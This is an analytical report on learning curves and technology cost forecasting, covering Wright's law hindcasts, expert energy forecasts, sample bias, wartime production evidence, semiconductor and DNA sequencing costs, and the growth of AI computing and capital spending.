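Variation in past production growth improves the forecast, because it shows how cost responds when production speeds up or slows down. But cumulative production is a running total, so its growth varies very little. If output normally grows by 10% a year, even a year of halved output raises the total by about 5%. At that growth rate, fluctuations in the growth of cumulative production are only about 22% as large as those in output growth, according to an approximation by Lafond and colleagues.

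By their figures, variation in production reduces the second term of the error formula by only 4% for transistors, but by 64% for magnesium, whose output was erratic. Most products are more like transistors, so the equivalence that Sahal pointed out nearly held, and the hindcasts of Wright's law and Moore's law usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

Wright's law was slightly more accurate at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. Lafond and colleagues also gave it the actual production of the later years, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Errors in that prediction could easily cancel such a small advantage. Nagy and colleagues' result has the same limitation.

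If a government doubles the growth rate of cumulative production, r_f² and the second term in the formula both quadruple. Forecasts from Wright's law are therefore less certain for a rapid expansion than for business as usual, even though planning an expansion is the main reason to prefer Wright's law to Moore's law.

### Solar panels and batteries against expert forecasts

A forecasting rule with wide errors can still be worth using if the alternatives are worse. In energy, the alternatives are mostly expert surveys and large economic models, and both produced poor forecasts in the 2010s.

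*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams of energy modellers had produced them for a comparison reported in 2014, when four of the ten years had passed. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a fall of 23%, while the actual cost fell by 80%.

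Many of these models contain Wright's law. Their builders also limit how fast solar power can grow and set a floor on its cost, because otherwise the models tend to switch to the cheapest technology implausibly fast. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that justifies them.

The modellers do not intend their projections as forecasts, since each depends on assumed policies. Way and colleagues' hindcasts also used the actual growth of each technology, which the modellers could not know for the later years. With those growth figures, most later costs of solar power, wind power and batteries fell within the 95% ranges from Wright's law. The forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, were less accurate because the record was short and erratic. A fairer comparison uses a Wright's law forecast of 2020 solar costs that researchers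 published in 2010, without knowing how much solar power the world would build. Way and colleagues report that this forecast was far more accurate than any projection the modellers or the International Energy Agency made at the time.

Extending the trend would still have underestimated the fall in solar costs. They had fallen by roughly 10% a year for decades, and ten more years at that rate would have cut them by 65%, but they actually fell by 80%.

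Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared structured surveys of experts with four statistical methods based on Wright's or Moore's law. They made forecasts from various past dates, up to ten years ahead, and checked them against costs in 2019. The six technologies were nuclear power, solar panels, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*

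The statistical methods' central forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. For five of the six technologies, however, every method's forecasts were too high. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* cautions that six technologies are too few to show that statistical methods are generally better. The six are also related, so a single cause, such as the spread of climate policies, could have made most of the forecasts too high.

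Wind power is an example of this kind of forecasting error. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that onshore wind had a learning rate of 35 to 46% over five recent years, two to four times its long-term rate. Most experts did not expect costs to fall so fast, and a curve fitted to the long-term record would not have predicted it either.

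*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The paper recommends using the historical learning rate of 28% instead and forecasts $27 in 2050. At that learning rate, the price falls from $100 to $27 in four doublings of cumulative production, which would take about six years if production continued to grow by 60% a year, as it has been. The $27 forecast must therefore assume that growth soon slows a great deal, and its accuracy depends at least as much on that assumption as on the learning rate.

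Experts may do better when asked about a product's design instead of its price. In a method described in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate each component's complexity and need for customisation, then looked up the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83 to 100% of actual costs. This agrees with the theory that interdependent parts slow improvement, but the test covers three technologies whose histories were already known.

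### Forecasts and evaluations since 2025

*Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many published cost projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. In *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, Baumgärtner (2025) re-examined models that predict an approaching limit to the growth of solar and wind power. He found that many of their results did not hold up statistically, and that neither technology had clearly departed from exponential growth.

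However, Baumgärtner does not expect every cost to keep falling. He breaks electricity costs down into their components and concludes that solar power will probably become cheaper, but wind power may soon reach a cost floor. The modellers chose floors for solar without good evidence, but their mistake doesn't show that floors never exist.

The structure of a learning model can matter as much as its learning rate, as *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows for electrolysers. A forecaster has to decide, for instance, whether different designs share experience, whether countries do, and whether the electrolyser and the rest of the plant improve together. Different defensible choices gave materially different cost forecasts even at the same learning rate.

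The choice of period can matter even more, as a current forecast for space launches shows. *From Sputnik to Starship* projects that the cost of sending a kilogram to orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 in 2040 if payload keeps growing by 13.3% a year. Over 15 years, that growth would multiply cumulative payload about 6.5-fold, which under Wright's law with the paper's long-run exponent of 0.34 would lower the cost only to about $2,000, almost seven times the projected figure. The $300 projection also follows Wright's law but requires a much steeper curve, presumably one based on the years since 2010, when the paper finds that progress accelerated.

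### Which products enter the databases

The hindcasts show how well the curves predict the products in the databases, which are not a random sample of technologies. Nagy and colleagues used whatever records they could find with at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, which excluded any product that failed within ten years. Many of the records also came from published studies of learning curves, and the researchers had reason to choose products that showed one. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge a probable "strong sample bias". They think the traditional figure of a 20% fall per doubling almost certainly reflects such a bias in the early examples.

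Farmer and Lafond began with 66 products and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. They wanted to study only improving technologies, but they judged improvement from each product's complete record. A forecaster halfway through the history of nuclear power could not have known that it would be excluded. The tests therefore measure how accurate the forecasts are for products that turned out to improve, and leave out the risk that a promising product will not.

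That risk may be large. Four fifths of Farmer and Lafond's original 66 products were improving, but Way and colleagues believe that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies stay roughly constant. They give the example of carbon capture, whose costs have not fallen in 50 years of commercial use.

The 53 remaining products are also very similar to one another: by this report's count, 39 are chemicals or metals, and only four are computing or electronic hardware. Many of the chemical records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, when it was promoting the experience curve. These records end at about that time, so they cover the post-war boom but not the oil shocks that followed. The 6,391 hindcasts are also not independent tests, because they overlap and long records supply far more of them than short ones. Farmer and Lafond accounted for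 the overlap by simulating data sets of the same shape, and their results barely changed when they left out various products, but these checks cannot correct for products that were never in the database.

Almost none of the 66 records come from biology. DNA sequencing is the only genomics record, and Lafond and colleagues had to leave it out of their test of Wright's law. There are no records for synthetic DNA, drugs or vaccines. Of the five farm products and foods in the original list, milk and beer improved enough to stay, but maize, sugar and Brazilian sugar-cane ethanol did not. The evidence that Wright's law forecasts well therefore includes no test on biotechnology.

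Nobody knows how many failed products are missing from the databases, because products that never reached the market left no price or production figures. Someone assessing a new technology needs to know what share of similar technologies improved for decades, and that share can't be calculated from databases made up mostly of survivors.

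## Does production cause the fall in cost? Wartime and statistical evidence

Wright's law can forecast a price well even if production did little to lower it. Price records rarely show how much of the fall production caused, because of what economists call reverse causation. When a product becomes cheaper for any reason, people buy more of it and its makers produce more, so low costs appear alongside high cumulative production.

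### Learning curves without learning

Nordhaus worked out how far a fitted learning curve can mislead, in a working paper of 2009 that he published in 2014. In his model of the feedback between price and production, cost falls each year at the rate p = h + b·g. Here h is exogenous progress, b the true experience exponent and g the growth rate of output. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production measures the ratio of p to g:

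observed exponent = p/g = b + h/g

The observed exponent is too high whenever output is growing and some progress is exogenous. Output growth in turn depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, and on z, the growth in demand that has nothing to do with price. Substituting for g gives

observed exponent = (h + bz) / (εh + z)

In Nordhaus's example, exogenous progress is 1% a year, the price elasticity of demand is 1, and demand grows by 4% a year for other reasons. If there is no learning, the true exponent b is zero, but the observed exponent is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so the analyst reports a learning rate of 13%. If b is 0.25, the observed exponent is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, and the analyst reports a learning rate of 24% when the true rate is 16%.

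The error is h(1 − εb)/(εh + z), which is positive only if εb is less than 1. Nordhaus's text reverses this inequality.

If sales grow only because prices fall, z is zero and the observed exponent is 1/ε, whatever the value of b. The slope then measures how strongly buyers respond to price and contains no information about learning.

The obvious remedy is to include a time trend in the regression, to separate the effect of experience from that of the passage of time. Nordhaus tried this on American data. For the whole non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2007, experience alone gave a believable exponent of 0.28. Adding a time trend raised the exponent to 2.15. By this report's calculation, that would mean costs fell 77% with each doubling of output while technology otherwise got worse by about 7% a year.

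He then fitted curves to 34 industries. Without a time trend, only four of the exponents lay between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible, and half were above 1.16. The exponents estimated with a trend had a correlation of only 0.009 with those estimated without one.

These industries are a poor test of learning inside a factory, because they are as broad as farming and retail and Nordhaus inferred the fall in their costs by comparing hourly pay with product prices. But the regressions failed because output had grown too smoothly to separate the effect of experience from that of time, and most records of single products have the same problem.

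An exponent that is too high causes the most harm in models that choose between technologies, such as those used to plan energy systems. These models credit each unit produced today with the savings it will bring later. Nordhaus calculated that if a model assumes an exponent of 0.2 when all progress is exogenous, a unit that costs a dollar appears to cost 49 to 61 cents at a discount rate of 5%.

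### The budgets of the sequencing centres

NHGRI's records show how easily a steep curve can arise in this way. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* lists costs and the total amount of DNA that the institute's centres had sequenced by each date. The exponents below were calculated for this report from those tables.

From September 2001 to May 2022, the cost per megabase fell from $5,292 to $0.006, a factor of about 880,000. The centres' cumulative output rose from 16,200 megabases to 19.9 billion, a factor of about 1.2 million. The exponent between these two points is

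ln(882,000) / ln(1,230,000) = 13.69 / 14.02 = 0.98

This corresponds to a learning rate of 49%, higher than that of almost any product in the forecasting studies.

A constant budget would give nearly the same exponent even if nobody learned anything from production. Suppose a laboratory has sequenced 1,000 megabases and spends $1 million a year from now on, while discoveries made elsewhere halve the price every year.

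| Year | Price per megabase | Megabases bought | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | $500 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | $250 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | $125 | 8,000 | 16,000 |

The cumulative total doubles whenever the price halves, so the exponent is exactly 1. Nordhaus's formula also gives an observed exponent of 1/ε = 1, because a constant budget means that the elasticity of demand, ε, is 1 and that demand does not grow for any other reason.

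NHGRI's spending changed far less than the price of sequencing did. The centres' combined budget peaked at $199 million in 2002 and had fallen to $60 million by 2020, roughly a threefold change.

The exponent was about 0.7 up to October 2007, 1.2 over the next four years and 0.7 after that. A steady budget can explain much of this pattern too. When the price suddenly starts to fall faster, the cumulative total takes time to catch up, so the exponent rises above 1 for a while. When the fall slows, the exponent drops below 1.

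Another probable cause of the low exponent before 2007 is that the tables leave out earlier output. The centres produced another 16,112 megabases in the six months after September 2001, so the starting figure of 16,200 looks like the output of a single reporting period. If the true total at that date was three times as large, the exponent rises to 1.03 for the period up to 2007 and to 1.06 for the whole record.

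The centres and their suppliers surely learned something in twenty years. But the curve would look much the same if they had not.

### American production in the Second World War

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, researchers need a case in which production changed abruptly for reasons other than price. American production in the Second World War comes close. In 1940 price was one of twelve criteria for awarding military contracts. In March 1942 the War Production Board dropped price and cut the list to three criteria: fast delivery, little need for new machinery, and keeping the best factories free for the most difficult products. Output rose sharply, then levelled off or fell as military needs changed.

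Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used the Second World War as a natural experiment. One of their examples is an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. Economies of scale can't easily explain the continued fall, since they should shrink when output does. Either accumulated experience or a trend that depends only on time can explain it.

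To separate the effect of production from the effect of time, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer combined data on many products whose output rose and fell at different times. For each of three data sets, they estimated how much cost changed with cumulative production and how much it changed each month regardless of production.

| Data | Exponent without a time trend | Exponent with a time trend | Share of the fall due to the trend |
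|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 0.253 | 0.217 | 33% |
| Cost per unit, 523 military products | 0.098 | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | 0.189 | 0.106 | 54% |

Experience lowered costs in all three, but an ordinary learning curve overstated its effect, by more than two thirds in the data on costs and prices. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and exogenous progress contributed roughly equally. With an even split, halving the growth rate of cumulative production would slow the fall in cost by a quarter, rather than by the half that Wright's law alone predicts.

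The time trend for labour per unit is a fall of about 23% a year. Productivity in American business after the war rose by only about 1% a year in Nordhaus's data, so this trend must include more than ordinary technical progress. It probably includes new machinery, which also explains much of the productivity growth in the shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also lacked monthly figures for research on each product, which may have inflated both the trend and the effect of experience.

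The results for labour are the most reliable, because they barely changed when each product was allowed its own time trend. The effect of experience on contract prices disappeared under the same test, although the margin of error was wide enough to include the original estimate. Cumulative production and time were still correlated in the wartime data, at 0.59 to 0.86, but less strongly than in an earlier study of chemicals, where the correlation was more than 0.9.

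How much manufacturers had produced before the war was also partly a guess. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found that the share due to the trend could not exceed about 70% without implausible guesses.

Products also differed greatly in how much their costs responded to experience. The prices of Quartermaster goods, such as clothing, even rose during the war, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer left them out of the estimate for contract prices. Clothing makers had already produced so much before 1940 that wartime orders added relatively little to their experience. The average result is therefore a poor guide to how extra orders would affect the cost of any one product.

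### Aircraft plants that ran short of capacity

Even in wartime, the most productive factories could attract the most orders, because the government wanted more bombers for strategic reasons but bought them from the plants it expected to deliver. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found clear signs of this in monthly records from 61 American aircraft plants. The production lines that had built the most aircraft by May 1945 were already more productive than the others 16 months earlier. An ordinary learning-curve regression would include that earlier difference in its estimate of learning.

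Ilzetzki therefore looked for changes in demand unrelated to how well a particular plant was run. Military strategy determined how many bombers, fighters or transport aircraft the country needed. Orders for transport aircraft, for example, rose when American forces began hopping between islands in the Pacific and invaded Italy. For each production line, Ilzetzki predicted changes in demand from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants.

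A 1% rise in predicted demand increased output per hour of labour by about a third of 1% within a year. Output relative to labour and capital combined rose by a similar amount, so extra factory space alone does not explain the gain. By Ilzetzki's estimate, doubling current orders would reduce the labour per aircraft by about 21%, if the same ratio held for large increases. Wright's "eighty per cent curve" gives almost the same reduction, but for a doubling of the total number of aircraft ever built.

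After the same rise in demand, labour productivity grew about 60% more in plants that were already using their equipment heavily at the start of the war than in other plants. A plant with idle equipment can meet new orders by adding shifts, but a busy one has to find a better method. Managers replaced near-handmade construction with production lines, sent work to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism. The busy plants were also older on average, but allowing for age did not weaken the result.

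Ilzetzki's study is good evidence that demand raised productivity, but it doesn't establish whether the cause was experience or the scale of current production. A plant's current and cumulative output were closely correlated, and once Ilzetzki controlled for current output, the effect of cumulative output was short-lived. He considers this compatible with learning, because plants may also have been forgetting what they learned.

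Benkard's 2000 study of Lockheed airliners, cited by Ilzetzki, estimated that a manufacturer's experience fades by 5% a month. At that rate, a manufacturer loses 46% of its experience in a year without production, which raises its costs by about 22% if the learning curve's exponent is 0.32. If production is constant, experience levels off at the equivalent of 20 months' output. A government that buys early to lower costs would then have to keep buying, or other customers would have to take over, for the savings to last.

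The wartime evidence on forgetting is mixed. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped growing when the company cut production, and he rejected cumulative production as the cause of the earlier gains. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer say this does not hold across their larger data set. When they allowed experience to fade in their model, the share of the cost decline due to the time trend rose but stayed close to their main estimate.

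### Memory chips and foundries

One obvious way for chip plants to learn is to raise their yield, the share of chips that work. As many as 90% of chips can be defective when production of a new design begins, but that share can later fall below 10%. If the cost of processing a silicon wafer stays the same, raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip by 89%.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of DRAM memory chips made by 32 companies between 1974 and 1992. They had quarterly prices and shipments but no production costs. They inferred the costs from the prices by assuming that companies with larger market shares earned larger margins. Their measure of a company's experience was

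experience = own output + α × (output of other domestic firms) + γ × (output of foreign firms)

where all outputs are cumulative. If α and γ are zero, a company learns only from its own production, and if both are 1, it learns equally from everyone's.

The learning rate averaged about 20%. The estimates of α and γ averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a chip made by another company, domestic or foreign, added about a third as much experience as a chip the company made itself. Together, however, the other companies usually contributed more experience than the company's own production did. If each of their chips counted for 0.3, a company that had made a tenth of the world's chips would have gained about 73% of its experience from the others. A government that subsidised its own chipmakers would therefore also have lowered costs for their foreign competitors.

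Nordhaus's problem affects these estimates too. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average learning rate fell only to 18%, but the rates for some generations of chips changed much more. The rate for one-megabit chips dropped from 18% to 1%, while the rate for four-megabit chips rose from 19% to 32%, so the average is more trustworthy than the figure for any one generation.

Experience with one generation of chips helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases. The 2017 estimates of Lafond and colleagues imply a learning rate of 38% over 37 years of DRAM prices, nearly twice the average rate within a generation. This suggests that much of the long-run fall came from replacing one generation with another, which matters for long-run forecasts because producing more of the old chips did little to prepare manufacturers for the new ones.

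*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve in chip plants to deliberate work on yields and costs rather than to production itself. It also finds that some knowledge is lost when a company moves a new process out of the plant where it was developed.

More recent evidence comes from foundries, which manufacture chips for the companies that design them. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) used 17,089 survey responses from chip design companies about their orders between 2004 and 2019. Like Irwin and Klenow, they had to infer costs from prices. After allowing for changes over time that affected all foundries and products equally, they estimate a learning rate of about 22%.

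Unlike Irwin and Klenow, Goldberg and colleagues find that experience with one manufacturing technology also helps a foundry with others. The two results may both be right, because the studies cover different decades and different kinds of chip (Goldberg and colleagues excluded memory).

Goldberg and colleagues also find that foundries learn a great deal from production in other countries, and their estimate of learning is much smaller if they leave out this cross-border effect. They suggest that engineers who move abroad, shared customers and licensed technology could spread knowledge. But they acknowledge that the effect may partly reflect better equipment from suppliers, such as the machines that print circuits on silicon. If every foundry buys an improved machine for making a certain kind of chip, costs fall everywhere while world output of that chip rises. In the regression, the fall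 would look like the result of shared experience, even if it came from research at the machine's maker.

### Applying the results to sequencing and AI chips

The wartime factories mostly made large numbers of nearly identical products. Boeing built 6,981 B-17s and had settled the main design after the first 134. But the steepest falls in the cost of sequencing came when laboratories switched to new machines. The wartime results make it likely that a company gets better at making a given sequencer, or the chemicals for it, as it makes more of them. They don't show that sequencing more DNA with capillary machines helped anyone invent their replacements.

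It is also unclear whose production to count. Laboratories produce the bases, but manufacturers gain experience by making instruments, flow cells and reagents. When Illumina raises the output of a flow cell from 25 to 35 billion reads, its customers can sequence 40% more DNA without the company making any more flow cells. On a learning curve based on the number of bases sequenced, that improvement would appear as both lower cost and more experience. A better test would need manufacturers' production figures and a sharp change in orders unrelated to price.

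The foundry results are more directly relevant to AI chips, because companies such as NVIDIA design their chips and have foundries make them. If the 22% learning rate still holds, large orders for AI chips should help foundries raise their yields and lower the cost of each working chip. But making more of an existing chip does not add the specialised circuits and shorter number formats that produced much of the improvement in AI chips. Higher sales may have helped pay to design these features, though neither the wartime studies nor the foundry study measured this effect.

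Lower production costs also may not lead to lower prices for buyers. By the end of the war, American law limited aircraft makers' profit to 4% of cost, and the government could renegotiate contracts after the fact, so the government received most of the savings. Companies that sell AI chips face no such limit and can keep the savings as profit.

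## How much comes from capital spending

Part of the wartime fall in cost that looked like an effect of time probably came from spending on new machinery. Capital spending (money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and machines) can raise output by lowering the cost of each unit, through better equipment or larger plants, or by adding capacity at the same unit cost. A laboratory might halve its cost per base by replacing its DNA sequencer with a more efficient one. If it instead buys a second machine like the first, it can read twice as much DNA, but each base costs as much as before. Rapid growth in output therefore does not by itself show that costs are falling.

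### Shipyards and solar factories

American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War. The labour needed for each ship fell steeply, and economists came to treat the programme as a textbook case of learning by doing. Earlier studies lacked good figures for the yards' investment, which Thompson found in the US National Archives. His paper *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) concludes that investment explains up to half of the productivity growth that others had credited to learning. Some of the rest came from a decline in quality, since hastily welded hulls were more likely to crack.

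If a shipyard's labour per ship falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and investment accounts for half of that fall on a logarithmic scale, experience alone reduces labour by about 11% per doubling. The two effects partly overlap, because managers learn from production which machines to buy, and workers have to learn to use them.

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) takes an engineering approach that, unlike Thompson's statistical study, doesn't depend on the correlation between cost and production. The paper models the cost of a solar module using things an engineer can measure, such as its efficiency, the thickness of its silicon and the size of the plant that made it, and calculates how much each changed the cost. In 2015 dollars, the cost per watt fell from $29.07 in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08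 in 2012.

| Cause | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Lower price of silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per wafer | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer defective products | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% |

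The figure for larger plants after 2001 shows how the method works. Labour, electricity, maintenance and the wear on equipment together cost $2.33 per watt in 2001 and $0.38 in 2012. Several changes contributed to that fall, so Kavlak and colleagues multiply a representative cost for the period by the logarithm of the change due to plant size alone:

(C₁ − C₂) / ln(C₁ / C₂) × b · ln(K₂ / K₁)

C is the plant's running cost per watt, K is the number of modules a typical plant makes in a year, and b is a scaling factor. Its value is 0.27, so doubling a plant's size cuts these costs by 17%. Plants grew 41-fold, so the formula gives 1.95/1.81 × 0.27 × 3.72, or $1.08 of the $3.00 total fall.

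Over the whole period, Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59% of the fall to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning by doing. These shares depend on how they classified each cause. They counted only the reduction in defects as learning by doing, but acknowledge that routine practice may also have helped manufacturers use larger wafers and waste less silicon.

The totals also measure the fall in dollars, and $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001, when plants were small. The later fall was more important in percentage terms, since costs still dropped by almost three quarters. If each period is weighted by the logarithm of the factor by which costs fell, the share due to larger plants over the whole period rises from 11% to about 19%, by this report's calculation.

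The scaling factor is another weak point, because it comes from comparing plants of only two sizes. In an earlier study, Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the fall before 2001 to larger plants, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed 8%. His estimate was higher largely because he assumed that all costs, including materials, depend on plant size.

Larger plants and research both need money, and much of it came from firms that expected to sell more modules. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that market-expanding policies, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, caused roughly 60% of the fall in cost. This assumes that private companies did half of the effective research. If private research achieved nothing, the share would still be about a third. Buying solar panels therefore made them cheaper mostly by encouraging companies to invest, rather than by giving workers more practice.

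### Chip factories

Factories making solar modules became cheaper to run per module as they grew. Chip factories have also become more productive, but they have become much more expensive to build. According to a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of building one doubles about every four years. In 2022 the Taiwanese foundry TSMC put the cost of its first two factories in Arizona at about $40 billion. Finer circuits need more processing steps and more precise equipment, and each machine that prints the smallest features costs well over $100 million.

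Transistors can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive. Suppose the cost of a factory doubles over four years while the number of wafers it makes stays the same. If the number of transistors per wafer doubles every two years, as Moore expected, it quadruples in that time, and the capital cost per transistor halves. But if the number per wafer takes four years to double, the capital cost per transistor stays the same.

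The factory also has to run near full capacity to keep the cost per wafer low. A $20 billion factory that processes 50,000 wafers a month for five years adds about $6,700 to the cost of each wafer, or about $13,300 at half that output. Only a company with very large sales can afford such a plant, and the number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from more than twenty in the early 2000s to three (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) by the early 2020s. Large orders for AI chips help to fill these factories, but with so few suppliers, buyers may not receive the savings.

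### Public and private money in DNA sequencing

NHGRI, which has the best record of sequencing prices, spent less on its sequencing centres after 2002 as the price fell. Their combined budget grew from $23 million in 1996 to $199 million in 2002, then fell to $60 million by 2020 (not adjusted for inflation). The number of centres fell from twelve in 2000 to three in 2008. The figures for each centre in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* add up to $123 million in 2008 and $110 million in 2011, so spending fell slightly while sequencing costs were falling fastest.

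From September 2002 to August 2020, the cost per megabase fell about 430,000-fold. The centres could therefore buy about 130,000 times as much sequence with a budget less than a third as large. The lower price accounts for more than all of this growth, because the smaller budget alone would have reduced the amount they could buy. Other customers' spending grew, so this doesn't hold for the whole industry.

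NHGRI also paid for new sequencing technology through a separate programme. In February 2004 its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health, invited applications for grants to develop cheaper methods. According to The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*, sequencing a mammal's genome then cost $10 million to $50 million, and the agency hoped to cut this 10,000-fold in ten years. The ultimate goal was a human-sized genome for $1,000. NHGRI's average cost had fallen to $1,245 by October 2015 and first dropped below $1,000 in 2019.

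The programme was small for such an ambitious goal. It awarded about $220 million over ten years, according to Salisbury's interview with its director, Jeffery Schloss. NHGRI's sequencing centres received about $1.2 billion over the same period, by this report's sum of their budgets. Salisbury writes that the institute had invested to some degree in every sequencer on the market, but this includes grants to laboratories that received new machines early and worked out how to get better results from them. NHGRI later continued with smaller awards, including a round of about $6.7 million, according to its *Extramural Research News Features*.

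The grants can't account for the whole fall in price. The first of the new machines, from the American company 454 Life Sciences, went on sale in 2005, so its development must have been well under way when the programme began. The grants did spread the risk over many methods. In *New Grants Bolster Efforts to Generate Faster*, NHGRI's announcement of a round of awards in 2007, Schloss expected several successful and complementary technologies to emerge, but one company's method dominated the market for more than a decade.

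Private investors put in much more. Illumina acquired that method in 2007 when it bought Solexa for about $600 million, nearly three times what the grant programme awarded in ten years. The price of the whole company is not the same as the cost of developing its technology. Ultima had raised about $600 million by 2022, before its machines were on general sale. Investors can recover that much only from a very large number of customers. Spread over ten million genomes, $600 million comes to $60 per genome, as much as Ultima now advertises for the reagents.

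NHGRI's cost curve shows little of this investment directly. It includes the cost of incremental improvements, such as new chemistry for an existing machine, but excludes what the centres called "radical" development, such as testing a new type of machine. Money spent on inventing new sequencers enters the curve only if manufacturers recover it through their prices, and grants never need to be recovered. The curve is therefore a good record of the centres' sequencing costs, but not of society's total spending on reducing them.

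### Splitting the growth of AI computing

Most of the recent growth in AI computing came from higher spending. The computing power buyers get equals their spending multiplied by the chips' performance per dollar, and Epoch AI's quarterly data can be used to separate these two factors. Because the factors multiply, the table compares their logarithms. All figures in the table were calculated for this report.

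| Period | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing bought | Share due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to spring 2024 | 7.1-fold | 1.06-fold | 7.6-fold | 97% |
| Spring 2024 to late 2025 | 2.2-fold | 2.4-fold | 5.3-fold | 48% |
| Early 2023 to late 2025 | 16-fold | 2.5-fold | 40-fold | 75% |

Over the whole period, higher capital spending accounts for ln 15.9 / ln 40.3, or about three quarters, of the growth in computing. If buyers had kept spending at the level of early 2023, better chips would have given them 2.5 times as much computing per quarter by the end of 2025, instead of 40 times.

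The three-quarters figure is an average over two different periods. Up to spring 2024, almost all the growth came from larger budgets. After that, the switch to Blackwell chips contributed about as much as extra spending did. Annual spending on the chips in the data rose from $39 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025.

The computing used to train notable AI models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, as Epoch AI's earlier study of machine-learning GPUs found, cheaper hardware accounts for only a fifth to a quarter of that growth. The rest came from larger and more expensive machines, longer training runs and better use of the chips.

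This arithmetic doesn't measure causes, because better chips attract more spending and large sales pay for the design of better chips. Every dollar the cloud companies spend on AI hardware is revenue for chipmakers, according to the investment website Advisor Perspectives (2026). Without the spending boom, the chips of 2025 might have been worse, so capital may have contributed more than the table shows. Some of the spending went to NVIDIA's profits and bought no extra computing.

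In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If price-performance is still improving by 49% a year, spending must be growing by about 68% a year, which accounts for 57% of the growth in computing power. Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's price-performance estimate, that share could be anywhere from 45% to 66%. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and NVIDIA had not yet reported sales of its next-generation Rubin chips.

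### Can spending keep growing this fast?

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the construction. FactSet (2026) expected their combined capital spending to exceed $690 billion in the 2026 fiscal year. According to The Next Web (2026), analysts' forecasts of AI capital spending for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July. Epoch AI estimates total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

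For a long time these companies could pay for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. But from spring 2023 to early 2026, according to Epoch AI, their capital spending grew by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. Extending both trends, Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. According to Advisor Perspectives, it did so in the second quarter.

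According to Epoch AI's trends, Oracle was already spending more than it took in and Amazon was about to, but Microsoft would not do so until 2028. Amazon's cash flow after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose by 30%.

A profitable company that runs out of spare cash can keep building by using its reserves, borrowing, leasing equipment or selling shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. But these companies now depend more on investors' willingness to finance them. The cost of a data centre also reduces profits only gradually, because accountants spread it over the years the data centre is in use.

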